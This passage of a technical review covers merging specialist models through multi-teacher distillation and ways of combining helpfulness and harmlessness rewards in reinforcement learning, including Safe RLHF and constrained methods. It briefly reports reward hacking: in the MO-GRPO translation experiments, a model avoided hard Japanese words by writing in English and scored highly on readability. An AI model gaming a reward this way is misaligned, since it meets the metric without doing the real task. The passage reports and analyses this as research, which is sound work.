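MOPD has the highest average and the most even results, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning is small. The two are nearly tied on math. Software engineering accounts for over half of the gap in the average. MOPD solved 50.4% of the software engineering test problems and mixed reinforcement learning solved 48.8%, a difference of 8 problems out of 500 with one attempt at each. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

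Plain weight averaging recovered almost exactly a third. We would expect this if the specialists' changes behave roughly linearly, since averaging three models applies only a third of each change. Task arithmetic adds the changes together with a chosen scale, and it came close to mixed reinforcement learning without further training. The poor result for averaging is therefore weak evidence against merging weights in general, though task arithmetic requires some searching for the right scale.

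Ma and colleagues also found that MOPD levelled off after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. The MOPD figures exclude the 150,000 to 175,000 sequences used to train each teacher. The more secure advantage is that teams can train the specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only its own domain.

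On MiMo-V2-Flash, the student matched most of its teachers but not all of them:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (math) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
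| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The last two rows appear only in Xiaomi's original report. Ma and colleagues later listed only teachers trained with reinforcement learning, which leaves out the two largest shortfalls. The web-research teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, and the student recovered less than a third of the teacher's advantage. The best teacher for creative writing was the starting model, so the student only had to maintain its initial performance.

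Reflection AI tested Beam's student on 15 benchmarks, and the student beat the highest listed teacher score on 11. Its largest loss was on DeepSWE, a coding test, where it scored 40.2 against the agentic expert's 43.4. Its largest gain was on a banking-support test, where it scored 35.1 against the alignment expert's 26.0. This gain is harder to interpret because the table doesn't list the agentic expert's score, although both experts supervised some of the tool-use training. The agentic expert might have scored higher than both the student and the alignment expert.

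The other two developers describe the method without a comparison of this kind. DeepSeek replaced mixed reinforcement learning with distillation and says this practically avoids the losses seen with mixed training and weight merging. KwaiKAT also claims to avoid severe losses across domains, but its main results compare the merged model with other developers' models. The merged model scored 60.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the lowest of the five models compared, even though one of its teachers specialized in terminal use. Without that teacher's score, we can't tell whether the teacher was weak or the merged model failed to learn from it.

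### Teachers from outside the family

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Ma and colleagues replaced their math specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at math, and the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6 after it. With the version of distillation that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training broke down around step 18 and the score fell to 0.4.

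The initial divergence per token was 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the teacher that shared the student's starting point. When the student writes text that a teacher would rarely produce, most of the feedback is negative, so the student learns what to avoid but little about what the teacher would have written. A shared starting point therefore matters for distillation as it does for weight averaging, though distillation doesn't require the models' parameters to correspond.

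Long answers cause a similar problem even with related teachers, because small differences accumulate until the teacher is scoring text unlike anything in its own training. KwaiKAT compares the student's and teacher's lists of most likely tokens at each position and gives a token less weight when the lists overlap little. If the overlap stays low long enough, KwaiKAT excludes the rest of the answer from training. It also fine-tunes the student on the experts' own answers before this stage.

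Reflection AI begins the same way, with the experts' training data and answers the experts wrote. This step alone didn't recover the experts' performance, but the company found it important for recovering that performance through distillation.

### Prompts that fit two domains

Routing by domain works only if each prompt has an obvious teacher. Reflection AI sends math, science, coding and search tasks to the agentic expert, and conversation and safety prompts to the alignment expert. For instruction following and long documents, it picks either expert with equal probability for each answer. For some tool-use data, the split is 60–40 in favor of the agentic expert.

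Under random routing, the agentic expert scores an answer with probability $q$, and the expected loss at each token is a weighted sum of the KL divergences from the two experts. The target is therefore again a geometric mean, this time of the experts' next-token distributions. On these prompts Beam is a true multi-reference model, with $q$ as the reference weight. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, the student scored 78.7, compared with 66.3 for the agentic expert and 78.0 for the alignment expert, so the averaging did no visible harm there.

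Another risk remains with fixed routing, which is that the student might learn to behave like one expert when a prompt resembles that expert's training data and like the other expert otherwise. Reflection AI calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The models' reasoning did not degrade, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment expert.

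The second finding matters more for safety because a harmful request might look like an ordinary coding task, and a student that needs conversational cues to behave like the alignment expert could miss it. The company reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those averages don't show how much of the alignment expert's caution the student retains on prompts that look like agentic work.

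Developers also have to balance helpfulness against harmlessness separately from distillation. Reflection AI did this while training the alignment expert, which had to learn both. As a side effect of practising tool-use tasks in which simulated users left out details, the expert began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI corrected this by adding penalties to the reward.

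### How much of each domain

When one network learns several domains, updates for one can damage another. When Ma and colleagues trained the domains one after another, math accuracy fell while the model was learning software engineering. MOPD seems less prone to this damage. In a second round, they distilled again with new teachers for math and instruction following only. The merged model's average share of the original specialists' improvement rose from 94% to 99%, while its score in software engineering, which had no new teacher, fell by one problem. Even in the run where math collapsed, the model solved 51.2% of the software problems. MiMo-V2-Flash's loss in creative writing is the clearest sign that this damage still occurs.

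Each domain's share of the prompts acts as its weight in the training objective. If the student could match every teacher perfectly on that teacher's prompts, the shares would affect only how quickly it learned each domain. But if the domains compete for the same parameters, the shares also determine which teachers the student matches less closely.

Ma and colleagues fixed the shares of training samples at 35% math, 35% instruction following and 30% software engineering. With this mix, instruction following levels off after about 71,000 total samples and software engineering after about 100,000, so roughly 10,000 of the samples in between go to instruction following after it has stopped improving. Adaptive schedules, which Lin and colleagues list among recent work, change the shares during training.

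Each teacher's influence also depends on how the loss is averaged. Ma and colleagues average the loss within each answer, so every answer counts equally. Reflection AI averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a coding session with 50,000 tokens of the student's own text counts as much as 50 conversational answers of 1,000 tokens each. Unless the number of prompts compensates, the agentic expert will have more influence than its share of the tasks suggests.

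### Letting every teacher judge every answer

Lin and colleagues propose consensus MOPD (C-MOPD) to stop one domain from overwriting another. Every teacher scores every token, and the signal is +1, −1 or 0:

- If all the teachers find the token more likely than the student does, the signal is +1. If they all find it less likely, it is −1.
- If they disagree, the prompt's own teacher decides, unless another teacher opposes it by more than a threshold ε in log-probability.
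- If another teacher does oppose it that strongly, the signal is 0.

Suppose that on a coding prompt the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the coding teacher gives it 30%. With ε = 0.8, the math teacher can block the increase only if it gives the token less than about 9%. The other teachers can cancel an update but can't change its direction, which is always determined by the prompt's own teacher.

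The test used a 4-billion-parameter student with a math teacher and a coding teacher. These are average scores over six math and three coding benchmarks:

| | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 42.0 | 51.5 |
| The domain's own teacher | 66.0 | 60.9 |
| One teacher, KL signal | 64.1 | 55.4 |
| One teacher, ±1 signal | 65.1 | 55.2 |
| MOPD, both teachers | 64.2 | 55.8 |
| C-MOPD, ε = 0 | 64.2 | 55.9 |
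| C-MOPD, ε = 0.8 | 65.4 | 58.3 |

C-MOPD with ε = 0.8 did best among the trained students, but the table shows little of the problem C-MOPD is meant to solve. Ordinary MOPD with two teachers did as well in each domain as distillation from one, though the single-teacher coding run used different training data. The ±1 signal could explain nearly all of the gain in math, but it doesn't explain the gain in coding, most of which comes from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 27.9 to 32.9. The paper doesn't include a run with the ±1 signal, both teachers and no vetoes, which would show how much the vetoes contribute.

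The vetoes may work by keeping the student close to its starting model, rather than by protecting the other domain's skills. A math specialist's probabilities on coding prompts have probably changed little from the starting model's, so its veto limits how far the student can move, much like a KL penalty. This would fit the result with ε = 0, where the share of tokens with no signal rose above 90% during training. If this explanation is right, the rule would be harder to use with ten teachers, because any one of them could block an update. Every answer would also have to pass through all ten.

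## Combining several preference dimensions into one score

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response. A model that should be both helpful and harmless, such as Reflection AI's alignment expert, therefore has to learn from some combination of two scores. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$r(y)=\sum_j w_j\,r_j(y),\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, a gain of 3 points in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 7 points in harmlessness.

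### What a weighted sum can reach

Suppose a risky question has three possible answers. A full answer scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, a refusal scores (0, 1), and a cautious partial answer scores (0.4, 0.4). If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest total, whatever the value of $w$.

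Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue more generally that fixed weights miss the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. This is true when choosing among single answers but, in principle, not when choosing among policies. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both dimensions. Any two policies can be mixed this way, so the Pareto front of average scores never curves inwards. Lu and colleagues also argue that average scores depend nonlinearly on a network's parameters, but this matters only if the network can't represent such mixtures or training fails to find them.

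Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the best policy for a weighted sum of averages is Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive. This is because any improvement on one dimension without lowering the others would raise the sum.

Average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness don't show whether individual answers do well on both. A policy that alternates between helpful answers and harmless ones, but never gives an answer that is both, can have the same averages as a policy whose every answer scores 0.5 on each dimension. Both policies then get the same weighted sum. If each answer has to be acceptable on both dimensions, we need a nonlinear rule, applied to each answer before averaging.

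### Rules for individual responses

Several simple rules pick the partial answer:

| Rule | Full answer (1, 0) | Refusal (0, 1) | Partial answer (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Threshold: helpfulness if harmlessness is at least 0.3, otherwise harmlessness | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Worst dimension | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Meta used a threshold in *Llama 2* (2023). Two reward models gave each response a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$ between 0 and 1, and the combined reward was

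$$R(y)=\begin{cases}R_s(y) & \text{if the prompt was tagged as risky or } R_s(y)<0.15\\ R_h(y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety tests, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. On untagged prompts, the rule scored the unsafe responses above the threshold for helpfulness alone. Switching between the two scores can also rank an unsafe response above a safe one, reversing the intended order. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 keeps that score, while a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. Meta then rescaled the scores, which doesn't change their order.

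A threshold can also select preference pairs for DPO. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from a Llama 3 model. They preferred the highest-scoring safe response and rejected the lowest-scoring unsafe one, or the lowest-scoring response overall if all were safe. Training on safety and helpfulness prompts together raised the share of harmless responses from 46.7% to 99.5% and the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 54.4%. When they trained in two stages instead, the win rate was 39.6%.

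Multiplying scores works well when they lie between 0 and 1, but not when they can be negative, since two scores of −1 multiply to +1. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) rewards a program for correctness only if it passes every test, which amounts to multiplying one pass-or-fail score per test. It also multiplies the reward for speed by this result, so a fast but wrong program gets nothing for its speed. Because a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets no more for correctness than one that passes none, *CorrGRPO* adds smaller rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation and running without errors. OpenAI's safe-completions training also multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

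The worst-dimension rule, or max-min, scores each response by its lowest score on any dimension. It requires comparable scales and ignores any improvement on the better dimension, so (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) tie. It also has to be applied to single responses, because when applied to averages it prefers the alternating policy, whose lower average is 0.5. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) applies max-min to averages, by raising the weight of any task whose average reward is below the current weighted average. That makes sense for tasks with separate prompts, but it wouldn't make any single answer both helpful and harmless.

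### A transform that turns a sum into "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a smoother rule from the Bradley-Terry model. They call a response good on dimension $j$ if a judge would prefer it to some baseline response with reward $b_j$. The probability of that is $\sigma(r_j-b_j)$. If the judgments on different dimensions are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that a response is good on every dimension is the product of these terms. The logarithm of the product is a sum:

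$$u(y)=\sum_j\log\sigma\big(r_j(y)-b_j\big)$$

Using $u$ as the reward in the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that the response is good on every dimension.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two dimensions, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley-Terry rewards have the same sum, so training on that sum with β = 1 leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Training on the transformed sum instead multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by 0.81/0.446 ≈ 1.8. The transform also limits the benefit of raising an already high score. Raising a response's chance of beating the baseline from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by 10 with the raw reward, but by only 1.01 with the transformed one.

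How much the rule behaves like "and" depends on the scale of the rewards and their baselines. If the scores in our example are Bradley-Terry rewards and both baselines are 0, the full answer has a 36.6% chance of being good on both dimensions and the partial answer 35.8%, so the rule still ranks the full answer higher. If all rewards are ten times as large, the chances are 50% and 96%, and the rule ranks the partial answer higher. When rewards are far below their baselines, $\log\sigma$ is almost a straight line, and the rule trades one dimension against the other as a plain sum does.

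The baselines therefore serve as the weights. Raising the baseline for a dimension keeps further gains on that dimension valuable for longer. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the baseline. For both dimensions together, they used quantiles of the starting model's rewards. In reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness baseline from the median to the 75th percentile.

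They tested the transform with a small PaLM 2 model on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both dimensions. The transform did better than the best raw weighted sum at every KL distance, including small distances, where the policy has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward. This suggests that the "and" effect itself helped. The success measure favors the transform because it is close to what the transform optimizes, but the transform also did better on each dimension separately, including when another PaLM 2 model was the judge.

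For helpfulness, applying $\log\sigma$ without the baselines did worse than using the raw reward. Bradley-Terry rewards can shift by any constant for each prompt, so a fixed zero point means something different on each prompt.

### Rewards on different scales

Sums also depend on the units of each score. If harmlessness scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, equal weights give harmlessness ten times the influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the effect on GRPO. For a large group of responses, the correlation between reward $j$ and the advantage is

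$$\frac{s_j^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Cov}(r_j,r_i)}{s_j\,s}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of reward $j$ and $s$ that of the total. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the correlations are 0.10 and 0.995. The advantage then contains almost no information about the first reward.

In translation experiments with GRPO, one reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability reward varied more, and GRPO mostly optimized that one. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability.

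*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with adding rewards together before GRPO normalizes them. Suppose GRPO samples two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, the totals are (0, 1). If the other earns both points, they are (0, 2). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation turns both pairs into (−0.71, 0.71), so succeeding on two dimensions gives no stronger signal than succeeding on one.

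### Normalizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO apply the same repair, which Ichihara and colleagues published first. They normalize each reward within the group and only then add:

$$A(y)=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{r_j(y)-\mathrm{mean}(r_j)}{\mathrm{std}(r_j)}$$

MO-GRPO uses equal weights. In the example, (0, 1) still gives (−0.71, 0.71), but (0, 2) now gives (−1.41, 1.41). Changing the units of a reward no longer has any effect. GDPO, which NVIDIA developed, then divides all the advantages in a training batch by their standard deviation, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. (Its formula also subtracts the batch mean, but that is already zero because the advantages in each group sum to zero.)

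Liu and colleagues attribute GDPO's benefit to keeping more combinations of rewards distinct, though one of their examples is wrong. In it, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They claim GDPO would give nonzero advantages. But one reward is always 1 minus the other, so the normalized values are exact opposites, and with equal weights they sum to zero.

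*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two responses with the same weighted sum, whereas separate normalization generally can. But within one group, separate normalization is also a weighted sum, with weights $w_j/\mathrm{std}(r_j)$, so it still misses some differences between responses, though not the same ones. For a group containing the full answer, the refusal and the partial answer, it gives advantages of 0.13, 0.13 and −0.26, so training still makes the balanced, partial answer less likely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiving agents, notes a related limit, which is that a response that violates safety can get a positive total if its other rewards are high enough.

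Separate normalization changes how much each reward counts in each group, giving more influence to dimensions on which the responses differ little. Suppose that, of 16 responses, 15 stay within a length limit and 8 are correct. The standard deviations are then 0.25 for length and 0.52 for correctness, so separate normalization roughly doubles the weight of length relative to correctness.

This can magnify noise. Helpfulness scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same normalized gap as scores of 0 and 1, even if the reward model can't reliably tell the two responses apart. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for ordinary GRPO that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Normalizing each reward separately exposes every dimension to this problem, but summing first can also cause it. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns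 that conflicting rewards can leave totals with almost no spread, and that dividing by that small spread produces very large advantages.

The repair also does not always give every reward the same influence, although Ichihara and colleagues suggest that it does. Under their formula, two rewards with equal weights always correlate equally with the advantage, but three may not. If two of the three measure the same thing and the third is unrelated, the correlations are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. Overlapping rewards, such as those for valid syntax and successful compilation, therefore have more influence than an unrelated reward.

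### What the experiments found

In translation from English to Chinese, GRPO raised the share of the Llama model's outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. GPT-4o mini rated GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's 33.2% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 71.7% of the time.

Ichihara and colleagues closed most of that gap with a better reward. They added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, which raised GRPO's win rate to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%. In another test, they fixed each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance instead of computing them for each group. This also prevented the problem, so the rewards' scales seem to matter more than group-by-group normalization.

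Their other two tests are less informative. In the first, an artificial task with 50 possible actions, MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO. But the average values of all three rewards ranked the actions identically, and the rewards differed mainly in noise, so there was no conflict to balance. The second test paired a reward model that tends to favor long answers with a reward for matching a target length. MO-GRPO barely changed the starting model's scores on either. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but it also means training achieved almost nothing.

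Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, math and coding. In the tool-use test, correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores were 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. This version distinguishes more reward combinations than ordinary GRPO, so the number of distinctions can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is that format differences stay small without the division, whereas ordinary GRPO enlarges them whenever all the responses in a group are equally correct.

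In the math test, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
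| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length rewarded only if correct | 55.4 | 53.3 | 57.7 | 85.6 | 29.2 | 12.3 |

The methods differ in accuracy by at most about two problems. With the ordinary length reward, GDPO mostly reduced the damage the length limit did to accuracy. Across three models and five math benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in four, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO. But it broke the length limit less often in all 15, as we would expect from a method that gives rare violations more weight.

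Hu and colleagues found less benefit from GDPO. They trained coding models on seven rewards and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 points ahead with 7 billion. The comparison may have put GDPO at a disadvantage, because Hu and colleagues define each reward with its weight already included. If they normalized those rewards, they erased the weights, and correct formatting, weighted at 0.05, would count as much as passing every test, weighted at 0.60.

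Their own method, CorrGRPO, scored 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO. It adds the rewards as GRPO does but divides by the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations, including each reward's correlation with itself. This divisor is the same for every response in a group, so CorrGRPO changes the size of each group's update but not the rewards' relative weights. The coding comparison lacks the natural control, GRPO with no division.

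The formula can also fail when goals conflict. If two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated, the correlations sum to zero. The totals still differ unless the rewards have equal spreads, and dividing by almost zero makes the advantages enormous. In a group of two responses, this happens whenever each response wins on one dimension and the margins differ.

GDPO has nevertheless spread to other projects, including a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

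### Why lowering a weight may change little

A model can maximize an easy reward even when that reward has a modest weight. In Liu and colleagues' math runs, models learned to keep answers short within about 100 training steps, though correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

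Changing the reward itself, so that only correct answers earn the length reward, worked better. A short wrong answer then scores 0, a long correct one 1, and a short correct one 2. With the ordinary length reward, the short wrong answer and the long correct one would both score 1. The change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under both methods but also led to more long answers (last row of the table). With the new reward, lowering the weight steadily increased the number of long answers, as expected.

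### Weights that change during training

Rewards also become easier or harder to improve as training proceeds. *SAW* (2026) trained a tool-using model with equal weights and found that correctness levelled off early while format was still changing. SAW therefore adapts the weights to the stage of training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* uses a simpler, fixed schedule that gradually raises the weight of one reward.

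Lu and colleagues propose two adaptive methods. One keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the weighted reward by

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV})$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the hypervolume that the latest version of the policy added to the Pareto front on validation data. The factor is 0.5 when the policy adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot.

This multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it doesn't reweight the dimensions, despite the paper's title. In REINFORCE and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms, it only changes the size of the update. In standard GRPO it has no effect, because the standard deviation of each group's rewards is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels.

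Yet with the factor, GRPO's average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting, and its average length rose from 650 to 731 tokens in another. Unless the implementation leaves out the division, these gaps show how much results vary by chance. Across all three algorithms, the method was better on all three measures (accuracy, length and clarity) in four of nine settings, which is weak evidence that it helps.

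The other method changes the weights, using gradients to estimate how much learning each objective improves overall performance and giving more weight to the objectives that help most. Lu and colleagues report that it produces better Pareto fronts than three fixed weightings do, in fewer training steps. Three weightings cover only a few of the possible trade-offs, so a finer sweep of fixed weights might narrow the gap.

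Adaptive weights can focus training where improvement is still possible, and a developer can also derive the weights from a limit on harmfulness. But no schedule of weights would favor the partial answer in our example, because no single weighting does.

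## Maximizing one dimension under limits on the others

A weighted sum requires someone to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. It is often easier to say how much harm is acceptable. Constrained methods take such a limit as given and look for the most helpful policy that respects it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

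Here $r$ scores helpfulness, $c$ (the cost) scores harm and $d$ is the limit. Both averages run over the prompts and the policy's responses.

### From a limit to a weight

The standard tool is the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a charge of $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of average harm above it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)$$

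For a fixed λ, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so this is the ordinary penalized objective with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Its solution is therefore

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Maximizing helpfulness under a limit on harm thus amounts to maximizing a weighted sum, and the limit determines the weight. If we rescale the weights to sum to one, helpfulness has weight $1/(1+\lambda)$, harm has weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and the KL penalty coefficient becomes $\beta/(1+\lambda)$.

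To find λ, we put $\pi_\lambda$ back into the Lagrangian, which gives the dual function

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] + \lambda d$$

This function is convex, and its slope is $d$ minus the average harm of $\pi_\lambda$. It reaches its minimum where the average harm equals the limit $d$, or at λ = 0 if the policy meets the limit without a penalty. If some policy has average harm strictly below the limit, the policy at this minimum solves the constrained problem.

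Suppose the reference model answers a risky prompt half the time and refuses the other half. The answer scores 1 on both helpfulness and harm, and the refusal scores 0 on both. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 0.2 on expected harm, the policy may answer 20% of the time, which requires λ = 1.14. It would answer 50% of the time at λ = 1 and 80% of the time at λ = 0.86. A small β therefore makes the policy very sensitive to λ.

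Because the solution comes from a weighted sum, a limit on the average still doesn't favor the partial answer from the earlier example, which scored 0.4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If we require average harmlessness of at least 0.4 and ignore the KL penalty, the best policy gives the full answer 60% of the time and refuses the other 40%, for an average helpfulness of 0.6.

### Safe RLHF

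*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models. Its crowdworkers labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of the safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

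Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. For the cost model, comparisons alone were not enough, because they determine only the gaps between scores and a limit on cost requires a fixed zero. They therefore added terms to the cost model's loss that push the cost above zero for responses labeled harmful and below zero for those labeled safe.

Training then alternates between two updates:

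1. PPO updates the policy with the reward $(r-\lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$ and a KL penalty.
2. λ changes according to $\log\lambda \leftarrow \log\lambda + \alpha\lambda\,(\bar c - d)$, where $\bar c$ is a moving average of the policy's cost and α is a learning rate.

If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8%. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the policy updates from growing with λ. But Dai and colleagues don't divide the KL penalty, so its weight relative to helpfulness grows as λ rises.

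Alternating updates tend to overshoot. λ keeps rising for as long as harm exceeds the limit, so by the time harm reaches the limit, λ is too high and harm keeps falling. λ then drops until it is too low. In an idealized version without damping, λ and the policy can circle the solution forever. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that the standard updates are not guaranteed to converge even though the problem is convex. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri's (2025) dissertation on constrained reinforcement learning, likewise describes oscillation and weakly satisfied limits as frequent faults of such methods.

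*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the instability is avoidable. It gives two alternating algorithms that learn from human feedback without fitting a reward model, and proves that both converge to the global optimum. The number of updates and human comparisons they need grows polynomially with the required precision.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds. On a test set made up largely of risky prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, which by the usual Elo formula means they would prefer it about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. These gains don't show how much the limit itself contributed, because training also used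 newly collected labels in every round and, from the second round on, new prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating it. Dai and colleagues trained on $r-\nu c$ with seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100, and report that none matched one round of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged both dimensions. The derivation above implies that some fixed weight has the same optimal policy as the limit, provided the KL penalty is scaled to match. The advantage must therefore come from the training path, the KL penalty or gaps between the tested weights. They tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. They also don't divide the fixed-weight reward by $1+\nu$, so a larger weight on harm makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

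The limit also applies only to the cost model's scores. In the last round, that model correctly classified 85.9% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

### Computing the weight before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the alternation by noticing that the dual function contains no trained policy. $Z_\lambda(x)$ is an average over the reference's responses, so a developer can estimate it in advance. The method has three steps:

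1. Sample responses from the reference and score each for helpfulness and safety.
2. Find the λ that minimizes the estimated dual function. This is a convex problem with one variable per limit.
3. Train the policy once on the combined reward.

They use DPO for the last step. They draw the label for each pair of responses from the Bradley-Terry model, with the combined reward as the score. They require the policy's average safety score to exceed the reference's by a chosen margin. Because this limit is relative, any constant that the safety model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels, so the scores need no fixed zero.

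They tested this on Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, the predicted gain in safety was close to the gain measured after training. Both numbers came from the same cost model, so their agreement supports the calculation of λ but does not show whether people would find the responses as safe as predicted.

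The estimate is also limited to policies within log 128 ≈ 4.9 nats of KL divergence from the reference, because it reweights only 128 samples. If the reference gives a safe and useful answer only once in 10,000 attempts, that answer will usually be missing from the sample, and the calculated λ may be wrong.

A second version replaces the reward and cost models with two DPO models, one trained on helpfulness pairs and the other on safety pairs. It uses their implicit rewards to compute λ and to label the pairs for training a third model. Combining the models' log-probabilities combines their rewards, as in the averaging of specialists described earlier.

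### Aligning to one dimension at a time

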